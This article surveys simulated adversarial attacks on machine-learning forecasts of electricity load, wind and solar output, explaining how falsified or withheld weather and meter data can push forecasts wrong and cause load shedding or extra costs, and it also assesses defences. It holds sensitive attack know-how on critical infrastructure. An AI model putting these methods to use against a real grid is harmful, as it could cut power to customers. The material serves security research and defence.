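# Adversarial manipulation of machine-learning forecasts and automated dispatch in power systems

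## How a forecast becomes an operating decision

Adversarial manipulation of a machine-learning forecast means deliberately falsifying the data that a forecasting model reads or learns from so that its prediction is wrong. In power systems, these models predict electricity demand, wind and solar output, and prices. Production on a grid has to match consumption at every moment, but many power plants need hours of notice before they can produce electricity. Grid operators therefore use forecasts to decide a day ahead which plants to have ready. Some of those forecasts now come from machine-learning models, which are programs whose internal numbers, called parameters, are fitted to past data instead of being set by rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers are also training models to choose the output of generators directly, so learned models would make both the forecast and the dispatch decision.

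In much of the United States, independent operators make these decisions. According to a tutorial from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), these operators own no transmission lines but centrally choose which plants run and then send them new instructions every five minutes. PJM Interconnection does this for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does it for about 90% of the state's electricity demand.

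### The operating day

The day's planning starts with a load forecast, a prediction of electricity demand for the next hours or the next day. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, which they believed to be the first security study of load forecasting, describe a typical model. Its inputs are past load, temperatures, and markers for the kind of weather, the hour, the day of the week and the season. In symbols,

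L̂(t+k) = f_θ(X(t−H), …, X(t))

where X(t) holds all the inputs for hour t, H is how many hours back the model looks, k is how far ahead it predicts, and L̂ is the forecast. The letter θ stands for the parameters. Training means choosing θ so that the forecasts differ as little as possible, on average, from the loads that customers really drew. During training the model sees recorded data. In use it has to work from weather forecasts, and Chen and colleagues point out that these mostly come from outside services. Part of what decides tomorrow's forecast is thus data that the grid operator neither measures nor controls.

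The next step is unit commitment, which determines which plants will be switched on and when. PJM (2024) presents both this step and the later dispatch as optimization problems. A solver minimizes total production cost (or maximizes the combined benefit to buyers and sellers) within the limits of each plant and the transmission network, while keeping a required amount of reserve. The load forecast is one of the inputs. In the simplified version that Chen and colleagues use, the solver minimizes the cost of running, starting and stopping plants, on condition that planned output in every hour equals the forecast L̂. The solver treats the forecast as a fixed requirement and does not check whether it is correct.

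Real markets add a bidding stage between the forecast and the commitment of plants. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, describes a day-ahead market in which the operator picks the cheapest offers that can meet expected demand for each hour of the next day, and the result is financially binding. At PJM, this market clears against the demand that buyers have bid for, which can be lower than PJM's own forecast. PJM (2026), in a draft on reserve reform, says its staff close the gap with a second calculation after the market has solved. This calculation compares the bids with the forecast and takes in newer information such as unplanned outages, and dispatchers can order more plants to run. A false load forecast would therefore act at PJM mostly through this later correction, whereas in the model of Chen and colleagues it acts on the whole schedule at once. Buyers' bids also rest on forecasts,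 so manipulated forecasts could affect the market stage too.

On the day itself, the operator runs economic dispatch, recalculating every few minutes how much each running plant should produce to meet current demand at the lowest cost. Chen and colleagues write this as the same kind of minimization, except that the actual load L replaces the forecast L̂ and only plants that the day-ahead schedule switched on can take part. Dispatch can therefore correct a forecast error only as far as those plants can adjust their output. If they cannot meet the actual load, the operator in the model disconnects customers to restore the balance, which is called load shedding.

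PJM's dispatch calculation also uses forecasts, but only for roughly ten minutes ahead. Its inputs include expected load, expected wind and solar output, and scheduled exchanges with neighbouring grids. Because it optimizes one interval at a time, it can use up the cheap, fast plants now and have none left when output must rise steeply an hour later. Dispatchers sometimes compensate by manually adjusting the load figure so that plants start increasing output early. Operators in California and New York instead repeatedly optimize over the next hour, acting only on the first interval each time.

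Wrong data can reach dispatch without an attacker. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) traces most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to the dispatch calculation, and warns that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. These accidental errors show that bad data can affect prices in a working market.

### What reserve covers

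Operating reserve is generating capacity that the operator holds ready for forecast errors and sudden failures. Operators have traditionally sized it for sudden failures. PJM's existing reserve markets mainly insure against the loss of a large plant, and the size of that potential loss hardly changes between the day-ahead plan and real time. Forecast error, by contrast, is largest a day ahead, shrinks slowly at first, and falls more sharply once delivery is seven or eight hours away.

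The relevant error is usually in net load, meaning demand minus wind and solar output. In 2023, PJM's hour-ahead net-load error exceeded its largest single contingency, the biggest sudden loss it plans for, in more than 130 hours, or about 1.5% of the year. PJM expects this share to grow as more wind and solar plants connect, until forecast uncertainty exceeds the largest contingency in most hours.

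Operators size the margin in several ways. Until 2022 PJM bought day-ahead reserve equal to its average rate of plant failure plus its average load forecast error, multiplied by the forecast peak. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, covers the 97th percentile of the previous twelve months' net-load errors for each hour. Both rules assume that tomorrow's errors will resemble past ones, but an attacker's error may not. Ordinary errors fall on both sides of the true value and at all hours, while an attacker can push the forecast in the harmful direction at the hour of peak demand. A percentile calculated from ordinary errors does not show how large a deliberate one could be.

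### Where learned models work today

Learned models are established in forecasting. In 2019, Chen and colleagues described neural networks and other statistical methods as well adopted in short-term load forecasting. ERCOT uses two learned tools. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their use at short notice. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour.

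According to PJM's survey of other operators, MISO, which covers much of the central United States, bases the requirement for one of its reserve products on a machine-learning model that rates current conditions as high, medium or low risk. This brings machine learning a step closer to the operating decision, because the rating is used to set how much capacity to buy.

These operators still use conventional solvers for commitment and dispatch. ERCOT lists machine learning only as a possible future aid to its security-constrained optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator output the network can carry even if a line or plant fails. This calculation is slow enough today that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time. Academic researchers have proposed optimization proxies, neural networks that imitate the solver and run much faster, but no operator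 named here reports using one to run its grid.

PJM's AI trials have often ended before production, for ordinary reasons. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a machine-learning forecast of power exchanges with neighbouring grids performed very well on some connections. PJM planned to put it into service but dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. A method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency also passed its tests, but PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it was issued. Such human checks are one of the safeguards that can prevent a bad forecast from causing harm.

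### Too high and too low

A forecast that is too high leads the operator to start plants that are not needed that day. Customers still have power, but starting the extra plants costs money, and they then run at low output in place of cheaper ones. PJM makes a compensating payment, known as uplift, to a plant that runs outside the market on dispatchers' orders and does not earn back its costs.

A forecast that is too low can leave too few plants running, and some of the idle ones cannot start in time. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two identical generators over four time steps. In one case, only one generator is running because of the false forecast, and the actual load exceeds its capacity. In another, the running generator has enough capacity but cannot increase its output fast enough to follow a steep rise in demand that was missing from the forecast. A forecast can therefore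 cause a shortage even when its peak is about right, if it is wrong about how quickly demand rises.

In this hypothetical example, true load at the peak hour will be 8,000 MW. The operator commits capacity equal to the forecast plus a reserve of 3% of the forecast, the reserve rule Chen and colleagues use in their simulations.

| Forecast (MW) | Reserve at 3% (MW) | Committed capacity (MW) | Capacity minus true load (MW) |
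|---|---|---|---|
| 7,600 (pushed down) | 228 | 7,828 | −172 |
| 8,000 (accurate) | 240 | 8,240 | +240 |
| 8,400 (pushed up) | 252 | 8,652 | +652 |

With the forecast pushed down by 5%, the committed plants fall 172 MW short even at full output. The reserve is also slightly smaller, because the rule sets it as a percentage of the false forecast. The shortage is the actual load minus 1.03 times the forecast (L − 1.03 × L̂), so it appears once the forecast drops below about 7,767 MW. At that point the forecast is 2.9% too low, and there is no reserve left to cover a plant failure.

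Suppose now that a 300 MW quick-start plant, such as a gas turbine that can reach full output within minutes, stands idle nearby. Starting it raises capacity to 8,128 MW and ends the shortage, but leaves a reserve of only 128 MW instead of the usual 240 MW that an accurate forecast would have provided. If the plant's power costs $110 more per megawatt-hour than power from the plant that should have been running, covering the missing 172 MW costs an extra $18,920 an hour, or $56,760 over a three-hour peak.

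Without the quick-start plant, the operator has to disconnect 172 MW of customer demand. Over the same three hours, customers go without 516 MWh of electricity. Economists value such losses far above the normal price of electricity. At an assumed $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss comes to $5.16 million.

The 8,400 MW forecast results in 412 MW more committed capacity than an accurate one would. If that capacity is a single plant that costs $12,000 to start, cannot run below 160 MW, and produces power for $10 per megawatt-hour more than the power it displaces, running it at its minimum for eight hours brings the cost of the mistake to $24,800. That is about 0.5% of the cost of the blackout, although both forecasts were off by 400 MW.

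The ratio depends on invented prices, and the example omits several factors that would make the low case less severe. Plants come in large blocks, so an operator often has more capacity running than the rule requires. Neighbouring grids may have power to sell. Newer forecasts also arrive through the day, so if an attacker falsified only the day-ahead data, the operator might act on a later forecast while there was still time to start another plant. However, the example also ignores the transmission network, which could make the low case worse, because 300 MW of idle capacity is no help if the lines between it and the shortage are full. The outcome of a given forecast error depends largely on what generation, imports and transmission capacity are available that day.

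### What the attacker changes

An evasion attack falsifies the inputs of a model that is already trained, so that one or more of its outputs are wrong. The model itself stays as it was. Chen and colleagues observe that operators usually keep the trained model safe while feeding it data from outside, which is why they study false temperatures. Their attacker solves a small optimization problem:

choose δ to minimize γ · f_θ(X + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

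Here X is the true input and δ is the attacker's change to it, which in the study can affect only the temperature entries. The attacker looks for the δ within the limit ε that lowers the forecast most when the sign γ is +1, or raises it most when γ is −1. Unlike an engineer training the model, who adjusts θ to reduce the error on fixed data, the attacker leaves θ fixed and changes the data to increase the error.

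The bound ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change to the data that a study allows. The bars around δ denote a measure of the change's size, and the meaning of the limit depends on which measure is used. One measure counts the entries the attacker alters, another adds up the changes, and a third takes the largest single change, so that no temperature in the series may move by more than, say, a few degrees. Researchers intend the limit to represent what would escape notice, but whether it does depends on the checks a particular operator runs, which the formula does not include. Large errors within a small limit show that the model is sensitive, but showing that the attack would go undetected also requires testing the altered data against a realistic detector.

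How well the attacker can solve the problem depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including θ, and can calculate which changes to the input matter most. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals and has to learn about the model indirectly, but some black-box attackers know more than others. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the black-box attacker knows which family of model the operator uses, and has either a historical dataset with the same kinds of input or permission to query the model a limited number of times. Chen and colleagues consider such access plausible where a company sells forecasting as a service. Such access is less plausible for a model that runs inside a control centre.

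A poisoning attack comes earlier, when someone falsifies the data a model is trained on. Fitting then produces the wrong θ, and the model stays wrong until someone retrains it on clean data. It can therefore make errors even when its inputs are genuine, whereas an evasion attack lasts only as long as false inputs keep arriving. Walter and colleagues name poisoning among the risks of using AI at PJM and warn that the loss of accuracy could have significant consequences.

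Poisoning is hard to distinguish from a model's ordinary decline in accuracy. Learned models become less accurate when conditions differ from their training data, as happened in the spring of 2020, when pandemic restrictions cut PJM's average weekday peak by 10.4%. Walter and colleagues find it hard to say when such a decline should prompt a return to backup systems or retraining on newer data. An operator who sees errors gradually rising may suspect a change in customers' habits before suspecting tampering. Retraining is the usual remedy, but it is also when falsified records would enter the model.

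One defence works on the model itself. Adversarial training means training a model on deliberately falsified inputs so that it resists them later. In place of the average error on clean data, the engineer minimizes the average of the worst errors that any permitted change could cause:

choose θ to minimize the average, over the training data, of max |f_θ(X + δ) − L| with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training uses the same ε, here as a guess about how much future attackers will change the inputs. A model trained against temperature changes of two degrees is not guaranteed to resist changes of five, or to resist false load records if only the temperatures varied in training.

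### Two other kinds of attack

Breaking into control equipment is a more direct way to harm a grid than falsifying a forecast. An intruder who can send commands to switches or generators can disconnect them immediately. A false forecast does damage through the decisions that solvers and people base on it, often hours later, which gives those people time to notice. Falsifying a forecast is easier, though, because the attacker may need only to alter a data feed that originates outside the operator's network.

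The second kind is false data injection against state estimation, which uses thousands of meter readings to calculate the grid's present condition, chiefly the voltage at each point and its timing relative to the others. The readings overlap and must obey circuit laws, so one false value tends to conflict with nearby readings, and operators test for such conflicts. Researchers have long studied how to falsify several meters together so that the readings still agree. Chen and colleagues note that most of this work assumes an attacker who knows the system's full configuration and can alter meters or communications at will. A weather forecast can't be checked this way, because no circuit law ties tomorrow's temperature to another reading, though operators can compare the forecast with other forecasts or with past days.

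In practice the categories can overlap. Past load is an input to the forecast, so someone who gains access to an operator's records could falsify it, turning a conventional intrusion into an evasion or poisoning attack. ERCOT raises a related concern that a new machine-learning application may use some ERCOT data that was never considered sensitive. Once critical operating decisions depend on that data, its protection may have to be revised, at added cost.

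## Simulated attacks on load forecasts

The 2019 study by Chen and colleagues set the pattern for much of the later research. They trained forecasting models on real load data, falsified the temperatures those models received, and ran the resulting forecasts through a simulated power system. Earlier researchers had tested load forecasters on corrupted data, but *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) points out that they had not designed the corruption around a particular model. All the results below come from simulations.

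Chen and colleagues used hourly Swiss electricity consumption from January 2015 to mid-May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for the country's larger cities. They compared three kinds of neural network, training each on 80% of the data and keeping the rest for validation and testing. A feed-forward network processes all the past hours at once. A recurrent network (RNN) processes them in order and carries a running summary from each hour to the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with extra components that control what the summary keeps, which helps it use older hours. All three were small, with three or four layers, and the slowest took less than two and a half minutes to train on a laptop.

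The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the usual measure of load forecast accuracy, was between 1.5% and 1.7% on clean test data. Chen and colleagues then allowed two kinds of black-box attacker to change each temperature by at most 4°F (2.2°C).

| Measure | Feed-forward | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE on clean data | 1.68% | 1.58% | 1.51% |
| MAPE, attack found on a substitute model | 12.72% | 9.82% | 9.04% |
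| MAPE, attack found by querying the real model | 13.09% | 11.68% | 11.87% |

Even changes of at most 1°F moved the RNN's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, and changes of at most 5°F moved it by more than 1,200 MW. Swiss load in the data was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Attacks that lowered the forecast usually produced larger errors than attacks that raised it.

### Attacking a model from outside

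In the substitute method, the attacker trains a forecaster on historical records, finds which temperature changes mislead it, and makes the same changes to the real model's inputs. In the query method, the attacker compares the real model's forecasts for slightly different temperatures to estimate how strongly each input affects the forecast and in which direction. On the RNN, the query method did about as much damage as a white-box attack.

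Researchers call it transfer when an attack designed on one model also works on another. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has a full theory of why this happens. It is probably partly because two models fitted to the same history learn similar relationships. If a colder evening raises the forecast in one, it will tend to raise it in the other. The method in this study also used only the direction of each input's effect, so the substitute model could be wrong about the effect's strength and still be useful.

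The transfer test favoured the attacker because Chen and colleagues trained the substitute on the same data as the real model. They acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. The middle row of the table therefore describes an attacker who has a copy of the operator's training records, which is much more than public load statistics.

### From forecast error to shortages and costs

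Chen and colleagues fed the false forecasts into a simulated system of seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. The generators' costs and limits came from a textbook, so they do not represent Swiss plants. The system had no transmission lines and used the 3% reserve rule from the earlier example. The operator could not start more plants after setting the day-ahead schedule.

In a ten-week simulation of this system, the attacker lowered the forecasts, again with a limit of 4°F. Load shedding occurred on 19 of the 70 days (27%) with the substitute method and 22 days (31%) with the query method. The plants broke their ramp limits, which cap how fast they can change output, on 90% and 86% of days, respectively.

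Customers lost power on fewer than a third of the days, even though the average forecast error of around 10% was several times larger than the 3% reserve. The size of the plants may explain this. The seven generators total 11,900 MW, an average of 1,700 MW each, and an operator who needs a little more capacity has to switch on a whole plant. On many days, the schedule probably happened to have enough spare capacity to absorb the error. On other days, the large size of the plants made the effect of the error worse. In one example, the false forecast left a 1,500 MW generator off, and the midday load then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

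The ramp result is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues give no count of ramp violations with clean forecasts. Some of those 60 or so days might have had violations anyway in a system with so few plants. Chen and colleagues also count days without reporting how much energy customers lost, so a brief shortage of a few megawatts counts the same as a long one of several hundred.

The largest omission is that operators cannot correct the schedule. With newer forecasts and imports, they would probably have avoided load shedding on many of the simulated days by starting generators late, at high cost. The 27% and 31% are best read as the share of days when the day-ahead schedule was inadequate.

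Attacks that pushed load forecasts up raised operating costs. Over three weeks of randomly chosen test data, small temperature changes added little, mostly the cost of starting extra plants. Larger changes sometimes produced a completely different schedule, and on some days the added cost was four to five times the nominal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. This multiple compares a day's added cost with the cost of one normal hour, so the increase was about $288,000 to $360,000 on a day that would normally cost about $1.73 million, or 17% to 21%. The accompanying chart is consistent with this reading, since it plots the increase in cost and marks the normal hourly cost with a dashed line.

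### Ordinary weather errors and worst-case errors

Errors of 4°F are common in next-day temperature forecasts. If they regularly made load forecasts 10% wrong, operators would have noticed even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe their weather data as day-ahead forecasts, so the load forecast error of 1.5% to 1.7% without an attack should already include the effect of ordinary weather errors. The larger errors under attack must therefore come mainly from how the attacker arranges the temperature changes.

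A simple approximation shows how much the arrangement can matter. For small changes, the forecast moves by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where δᵢ is the change to temperature input i and gᵢ is the number of megawatts by which the forecast moves per degree of that input. An attacker who may change every input by up to ε picks the sign of each change so that all the terms add up, giving ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). If the changes have the same size but random, independent signs, most of them cancel, and the typical result is ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²). When all n inputs matter equally, the attacker does √n times better than chance. For a model with 24 hourly temperatures from each of four cities, n is 96 and the ratio is about ten. On that assumption, an attack that causes a 12% error corresponds to random errors of about 1.2%.

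Real weather errors, however, are correlated. When a cold front arrives late, the forecast is too cold in every city for hours. If the model had learned that, in winter, colder weather at any hour and in any city means more heating and more load, all the gᵢ would have the same sign, and a forecast that was uniformly 4°F too cold would do as much damage as the best possible attack. Unless such days were very rare in the test data, the models could hardly have kept their average error near 1.5%. It seems more likely that the learned effects have mixed signs and the attack raises some temperatures and lowers others in combinations that weather seldom produces. Chen and colleagues did not test random changes or a uniform shift of the same size, either of which would have helped settle the question.

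The response also looks too large to reflect how people use electricity. Swiss load in the data varied over a range of about 3,000 MW. If load changed by 500 MW for every 1°F, a 6°F difference would span that whole range, and temperatures commonly change by more than that between morning and afternoon. Even the 4°F result, a drop of more than 1,000 MW, implies about 250 MW per degree. Customers do not respond that strongly, so the networks had probably learned steep local responses to temperature that did not matter on clean data.

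A 4°F temperature error will not necessarily cause a 10% error in every load forecaster, and a model with a smoother response to temperature would be harder to attack. But all three networks had errors comparable to those in other studies of the time, so an operator who compared models only by MAPE, the usual accuracy test, would have had no reason to reject them.

The study also did not test whether anyone would catch the false temperatures. Chen and colleagues plotted the original and altered series together and judged them similar enough to escape an operator's notice. A check that compared several weather services, or looked for odd differences between neighbouring hours, might work better than visual inspection.

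### Networks and restoration after a blackout

A follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added transmission lines to the simulation. It used two standard test grids, one with 14 buses and one with 118. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Both grids had generating capacity of more than 1.5 times the yearly peak load, and the reserve stayed at 3% of the forecast. No load shedding occurred with clean forecasts, so the attack caused the shortages in this study.

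The attacker could falsify the load forecast at only some of the buses. On the 14-bus grid, an attacker who knew the network's layout and could change temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast at a single bus was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who did not know the layout chose buses at random and caused fewer shortages with the same number of buses, but the grid remained very vulnerable to them.

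Spare capacity gave little protection because the false forecasts changed where the operator expected demand to be. Some plants near the real demand stayed off, and the lines could not always carry enough power from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues show one example day for the 118-bus grid, on which falsifying five or ten of the load forecasts led to overloaded lines, generators at full output and load shedding. One day is enough to show that the effect can occur in a larger grid, but not how often. The simulations of both grids also used the two-step schedule of the earlier study, with no chance to start more plants later.

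*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studies how a local network restores power after a blackout, when a grid has even less room for error. The 123-bus network in the study splits into four microgrids, small sections that can run on their own, and each one reconnects customers in up to four stages. A planning program uses load forecasts to decide the order. The researchers falsified the weather data used to forecast load at seven buses, made a restoration plan from the resulting forecasts, and used an optimal power flow calculation to check whether the plan would work with the actual loads.

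Three of the four microgrids failed the check. The table compares the total load in the plan with the actual load at several stages.

| Microgrid and stage | Load in the plan (kW) | Actual load (kW) | Error | Stage works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stage 2 | 1,371 | 1,372 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 2, stage 3 | 3,004 | 3,013 | 0.3% | No |
| 3, stage 3 | 1,469 | 1,475 | 0.4% | No |
| 4, stage 1 | 648 | 669 | 3.1% | Yes |
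| 4, stage 2 | 2,822 | 2,844 | 0.8% | No |

The stage with the largest percentage error succeeded, while other stages failed with errors below 1%. The outcome depended on which generators could respond. Most inverter-based sources, such as batteries and solar units, had to produce exactly the planned output. Only one source in each microgrid could adjust to the actual load, and from the second stage on, the model limited how much that source's output could change between stages. In the lightest attack that caused a failure, 81% of the demand in microgrid 4 stayed without power, compared with 22% in microgrid 2 and about 1% in microgrid 3.

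These figures depend as much on the restoration plan as on the attack. The clean forecasts in the Swiss study had an average error of 1.5% or more for an entire country, and small groups of customers are usually harder to predict. A plan that fails when the load is 0.3% higher than expected would therefore often fail without an attacker. Demand after a blackout is especially uncertain because heaters, refrigerators and other appliances all start at once. Chao and colleagues' load model allows for an initial surge of 24% to 133% above normal, depending on the type of customer and the time of day. An operator using such a plan would need a margin for that surge, and the same margin would cover errors as small as those in the table. Chao and colleagues similarly suggest giving the fixed-output sources a larger share of the early load so that the adjustable ones have capacity left for later stages.

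### Attacks that change less data

Altering every temperature in a long series takes effort and may attract attention, so several researchers have studied how few an attacker needs to change. In the restoration study, each forecast used 72 hours of weather data. Changing the ten most influential entries increased the squared forecast error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did on an LSTM, and 3.4 times as much on a network that combined an LSTM with another design. When Chao and colleagues tested the effect on restoration, altering four to eight entries made three microgrids fail, while the standard attack altered 72 and made two fail. A limit on the average change would miss an attack like this because almost all the data are genuine.

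An attacker can also leave the values alone and stop some of them from arriving. Xu and Teng argue that this is much cheaper than falsification, since the attacker only has to block data and does not have to rewrite it and pass it on. Their forecaster receives six weather measurements (pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed) along with the date and time. The attacker cannot block the date and time, because the operator knows them anyway. When a measurement is missing, the operator fills the gap with a standard value, so the model receives

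zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ

where xᵢ is the true measurement, cᵢ is the fill-in value, and mᵢ is 1 if the measurement arrives and 0 if it does not. The attacker's only choice is which of the mᵢ to set to 0. The network was small enough for Xu and Teng to calculate the most damaging choice exactly, where most studies of this kind settle for a good approximation.

Blocking three measurements caused most of the damage, and letting the attacker block more added little. Filling the gaps with zeros made the model more vulnerable than filling them with average values. In some hours the attacker could not lower the forecast, because every possible gap either raised it or left it unchanged. An attacker who could block any of the six measurements consistently lowered the forecast more than one who falsified all six within limits. Blocking raised the forecast as much as falsification did only when the falsification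 limit was small, at about a tenth of each measurement's full range.

This experiment probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a control room. The forecaster received no past loads, so it depended on the weather far more than the Swiss models did, and its error on clean data was 6.07%. Missing data are also easy to notice. An operator who sees that three weather feeds have stopped can use yesterday's values or another provider's data, and either would usually be a better guess than a long-run average. But sensors and connections fail often enough that a gap may not make anyone suspect an attack.

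An attacker can also choose when to interfere. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studied a forecaster that receives readings continuously and predicts the next one. Its white-box attacker sees only recent data and interferes at fewer than 10% of time steps. The method was tested on electricity readings from one household and from 25 houses in and around Austin, Texas. At the attacked steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an earlier attack that interfered about as often but did not select its timing.

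This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of good timing. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that they attack when the model is most confident, as measured by the width of its prediction interval, the range in which it expects the next value to fall. But their rule selects the steps where this interval is unusually wide, which normally means that the model is less certain. They note that the intervals widen when consumption is volatile. Forecasts tend to be worse at those times even with genuine data, and the study counts errors only at the attacked steps. Without the error on genuine data at the same steps, it is impossible to tell how much of the 2.42 comes from the attack. Results from a single house are also weak evidence about a grid, because the ups and downs of many households largely cancel out in the total load.

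### Defences and their cost in accuracy

Researchers have mainly tried to protect load forecasters with adversarial training. Xu and Teng applied it to missing weather data. At each training step, they calculated which gaps would raise the forecast most and which would lower it most, then adjusted the model to reduce its errors on complete data and in those two worst cases at once. Afterwards, the attacks generally moved the forecast less than half as far. The model trained on gaps filled with zeros also resisted attacks on gaps filled with averages better than a model trained specifically for them.

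The defense also raised the error on days without an attack, from 6.07% to 6.88% or 6.95% depending on how the operator filled the gaps. Although the increase is less than one percentage point, it affects the operator every day. Under a reserve rule like PJM's until 2022, which included the average forecast error, the less accurate model would require another 65 to 70 MW of reserve on a grid with an 8,000 MW peak.

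In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Tang, Jiao and colleagues studied false load readings rather than false weather data. Their model predicted the next day's average load in one zone from the previous week's hourly loads, with an error of 7.6% on clean data. The attacker multiplied a block of readings by a constant, made them drift up and back down, or changed readings at random. Falsifying the most recent readings did the most damage.

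Tang and colleagues trained versions of the model on each of these patterns and accepted only those whose error without an attack stayed below 10%. The selected versions had errors of 9.7% to 9.8%. Each version also did better than the original against patterns it had not seen in training, which is useful because an operator cannot know in advance what an attacker will do. Versions with errors of 15% or more without an attack resisted strong attacks even better, but few operators would accept such a model for everyday use.

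The protected model outperformed the ordinary one only against strong attacks. Against weak attacks, or none, it did slightly worse. This weakens the case for the defence, because the strong attacks included doubling a whole day's load readings, which even a simple check should catch. The training did not help against smaller changes, which are more likely to get past such a check. Tang and colleagues suggest switching to the protected model only when a detector raises an alarm. That would avoid the loss of accuracy on days without an attack, but the operator would still be using the ordinary model whenever the detector missed one.

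Another defence is Bayesian training, which keeps a range of parameter sets that fit the data, rather than just one, and combines their forecasts. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one set may have little effect on the others, so the combined forecast should move less. Xu and Teng, and Chao and colleagues, mention this method among the defences that other researchers have proposed for load forecasting, but neither team tested it against its own attacks.

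Selective attacks can also be hard to detect. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested a detector that looks for inputs whose internal representation in the network differs from that of normal data. They scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. On the single-household data, with their simplest attack and smallest perturbation limit, the detector scored 0.37 against the earlier attack and 0.17 against the selective one. It still caught a large share of the altered readings, but it also flagged many genuine ones.

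## Simulated attacks on wind, solar and weather forecasts

Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so grid operators have to forecast supply as well as demand. A wind forecast that is too high has the same effect on the day-ahead plan as a load forecast that is too low, because the operator schedules too few other plants. Both forecasts also rely on outside data. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review of attacks on learned models in power grids, describes attackers who falsify the weather data that renewable forecasters get from third parties, much as Chen and colleagues falsified temperatures for load models.

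### Two wind power models

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) compares two models that use very different amounts of weather data. The first is an LSTM that forecasts a single wind farm's output over the next eight hours. Its inputs are the farm's output over the past 12 hours and one forecast wind speed for each hour ahead. The researchers trained a separate LSTM for each of ten Australian farms.

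The second model forecasts wind output for all of Germany from weather maps. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design made for images, which detects patterns among neighbouring points. Each map has 8,500 grid cells, and the network uses five hourly maps to forecast output for one hour.

A white-box attacker could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 m/s. According to the performance data of a common turbine, a change of that size should never alter output by more than 10% of the turbine's maximum. The table gives the resulting root mean square errors, averages that give large errors extra weight, as a percentage of installed capacity.

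| Training and test condition | Single farms (LSTM) | Germany (CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 12.90% | 5.24% |
| Ordinary training, random changes | 13.01% | 5.22% |
| Ordinary training, attack | 15.30% | 46.18% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 13.24% | 6.22% |
| Adversarial training, attack | 14.99% | 7.77% |

The attack raised the German model's typical error from about 0.5 GW to 4.6 GW per 10 GW of wind capacity. Random changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect, even though the researchers drew 100 sets of them for each forecast and kept the worst. This supports the explanation that most of the damage comes from how the attacker arranges the changes. The Swiss load study did not include this comparison.

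The two models probably differ so much because one has far more inputs than the other, as Heinrich and colleagues also suspect. By the same √n approximation as for the load models, coordinated changes are about 3 times as effective as random ones with the farm model's eight wind speeds, and about 200 times as effective with the German model's 42,500.

The attack moved the German forecast by about 40%, which cannot reflect how turbines behave, because a real change of 0.5 m/s in wind speed everywhere should change national output by at most 10% of capacity. An operator could check for this mismatch by putting the same wind speeds through an ordinary turbine formula and comparing the result with the network's forecast. A large gap would show that the forecast was unreliable, though not whether someone had tampered with the data.

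The farm model behaved more like a real wind farm. In one example, the attacker needed changes 20 times larger than the limit to produce the desired forecast, and the altered wind speeds rose and fell much as the false power forecast did. The attacker could alter only the wind speeds, so the farm's genuine past output may also have made the model harder to manipulate.

### Steering a forecast

An attacker who simply maximizes the error risks producing a forecast so strange that the operator rejects it. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also tested attacks that steered the forecast toward a chosen pattern: rising, falling, constant or zigzag output. They measured resistance with two scores, each capped at 1:

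performance score = exp(1 − E_attacked / E_clean)

deformation score = exp(1 − D_clean / D_attacked)

Here E is the forecast's error against true output, and D is its distance from the pattern the attacker wants. An attack that doubles the error gives a performance score of exp(−1), or about 0.37. An attack that halves the distance to the target gives a deformation score of about 0.37 as well. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either one is low.

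The farm model scored between 0.86 and 0.90 for the four patterns, and the German model scored 0.01 or less. The attacker could even make the German forecast follow the zigzag, which has no obvious use but shows how freely small changes could shape the output. The performance score penalizes accurate models more heavily because it measures the increase in error relative to the original error, so an increase from 5% to 10% scores the same as one from 13% to 26%. But the errors in the table show that the German model was also far more vulnerable in absolute terms.

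### What adversarial training gained and lost

Adversarial training cut the German model's error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77%, but raised its error without an attack from 5.24% to 6.22%. Judged by average error alone, the adversarially trained German model is better if attacks affect more than about 2.5% of forecasts. For the farm model, the threshold is about 52%, so an operator would have little reason to use adversarial training there.

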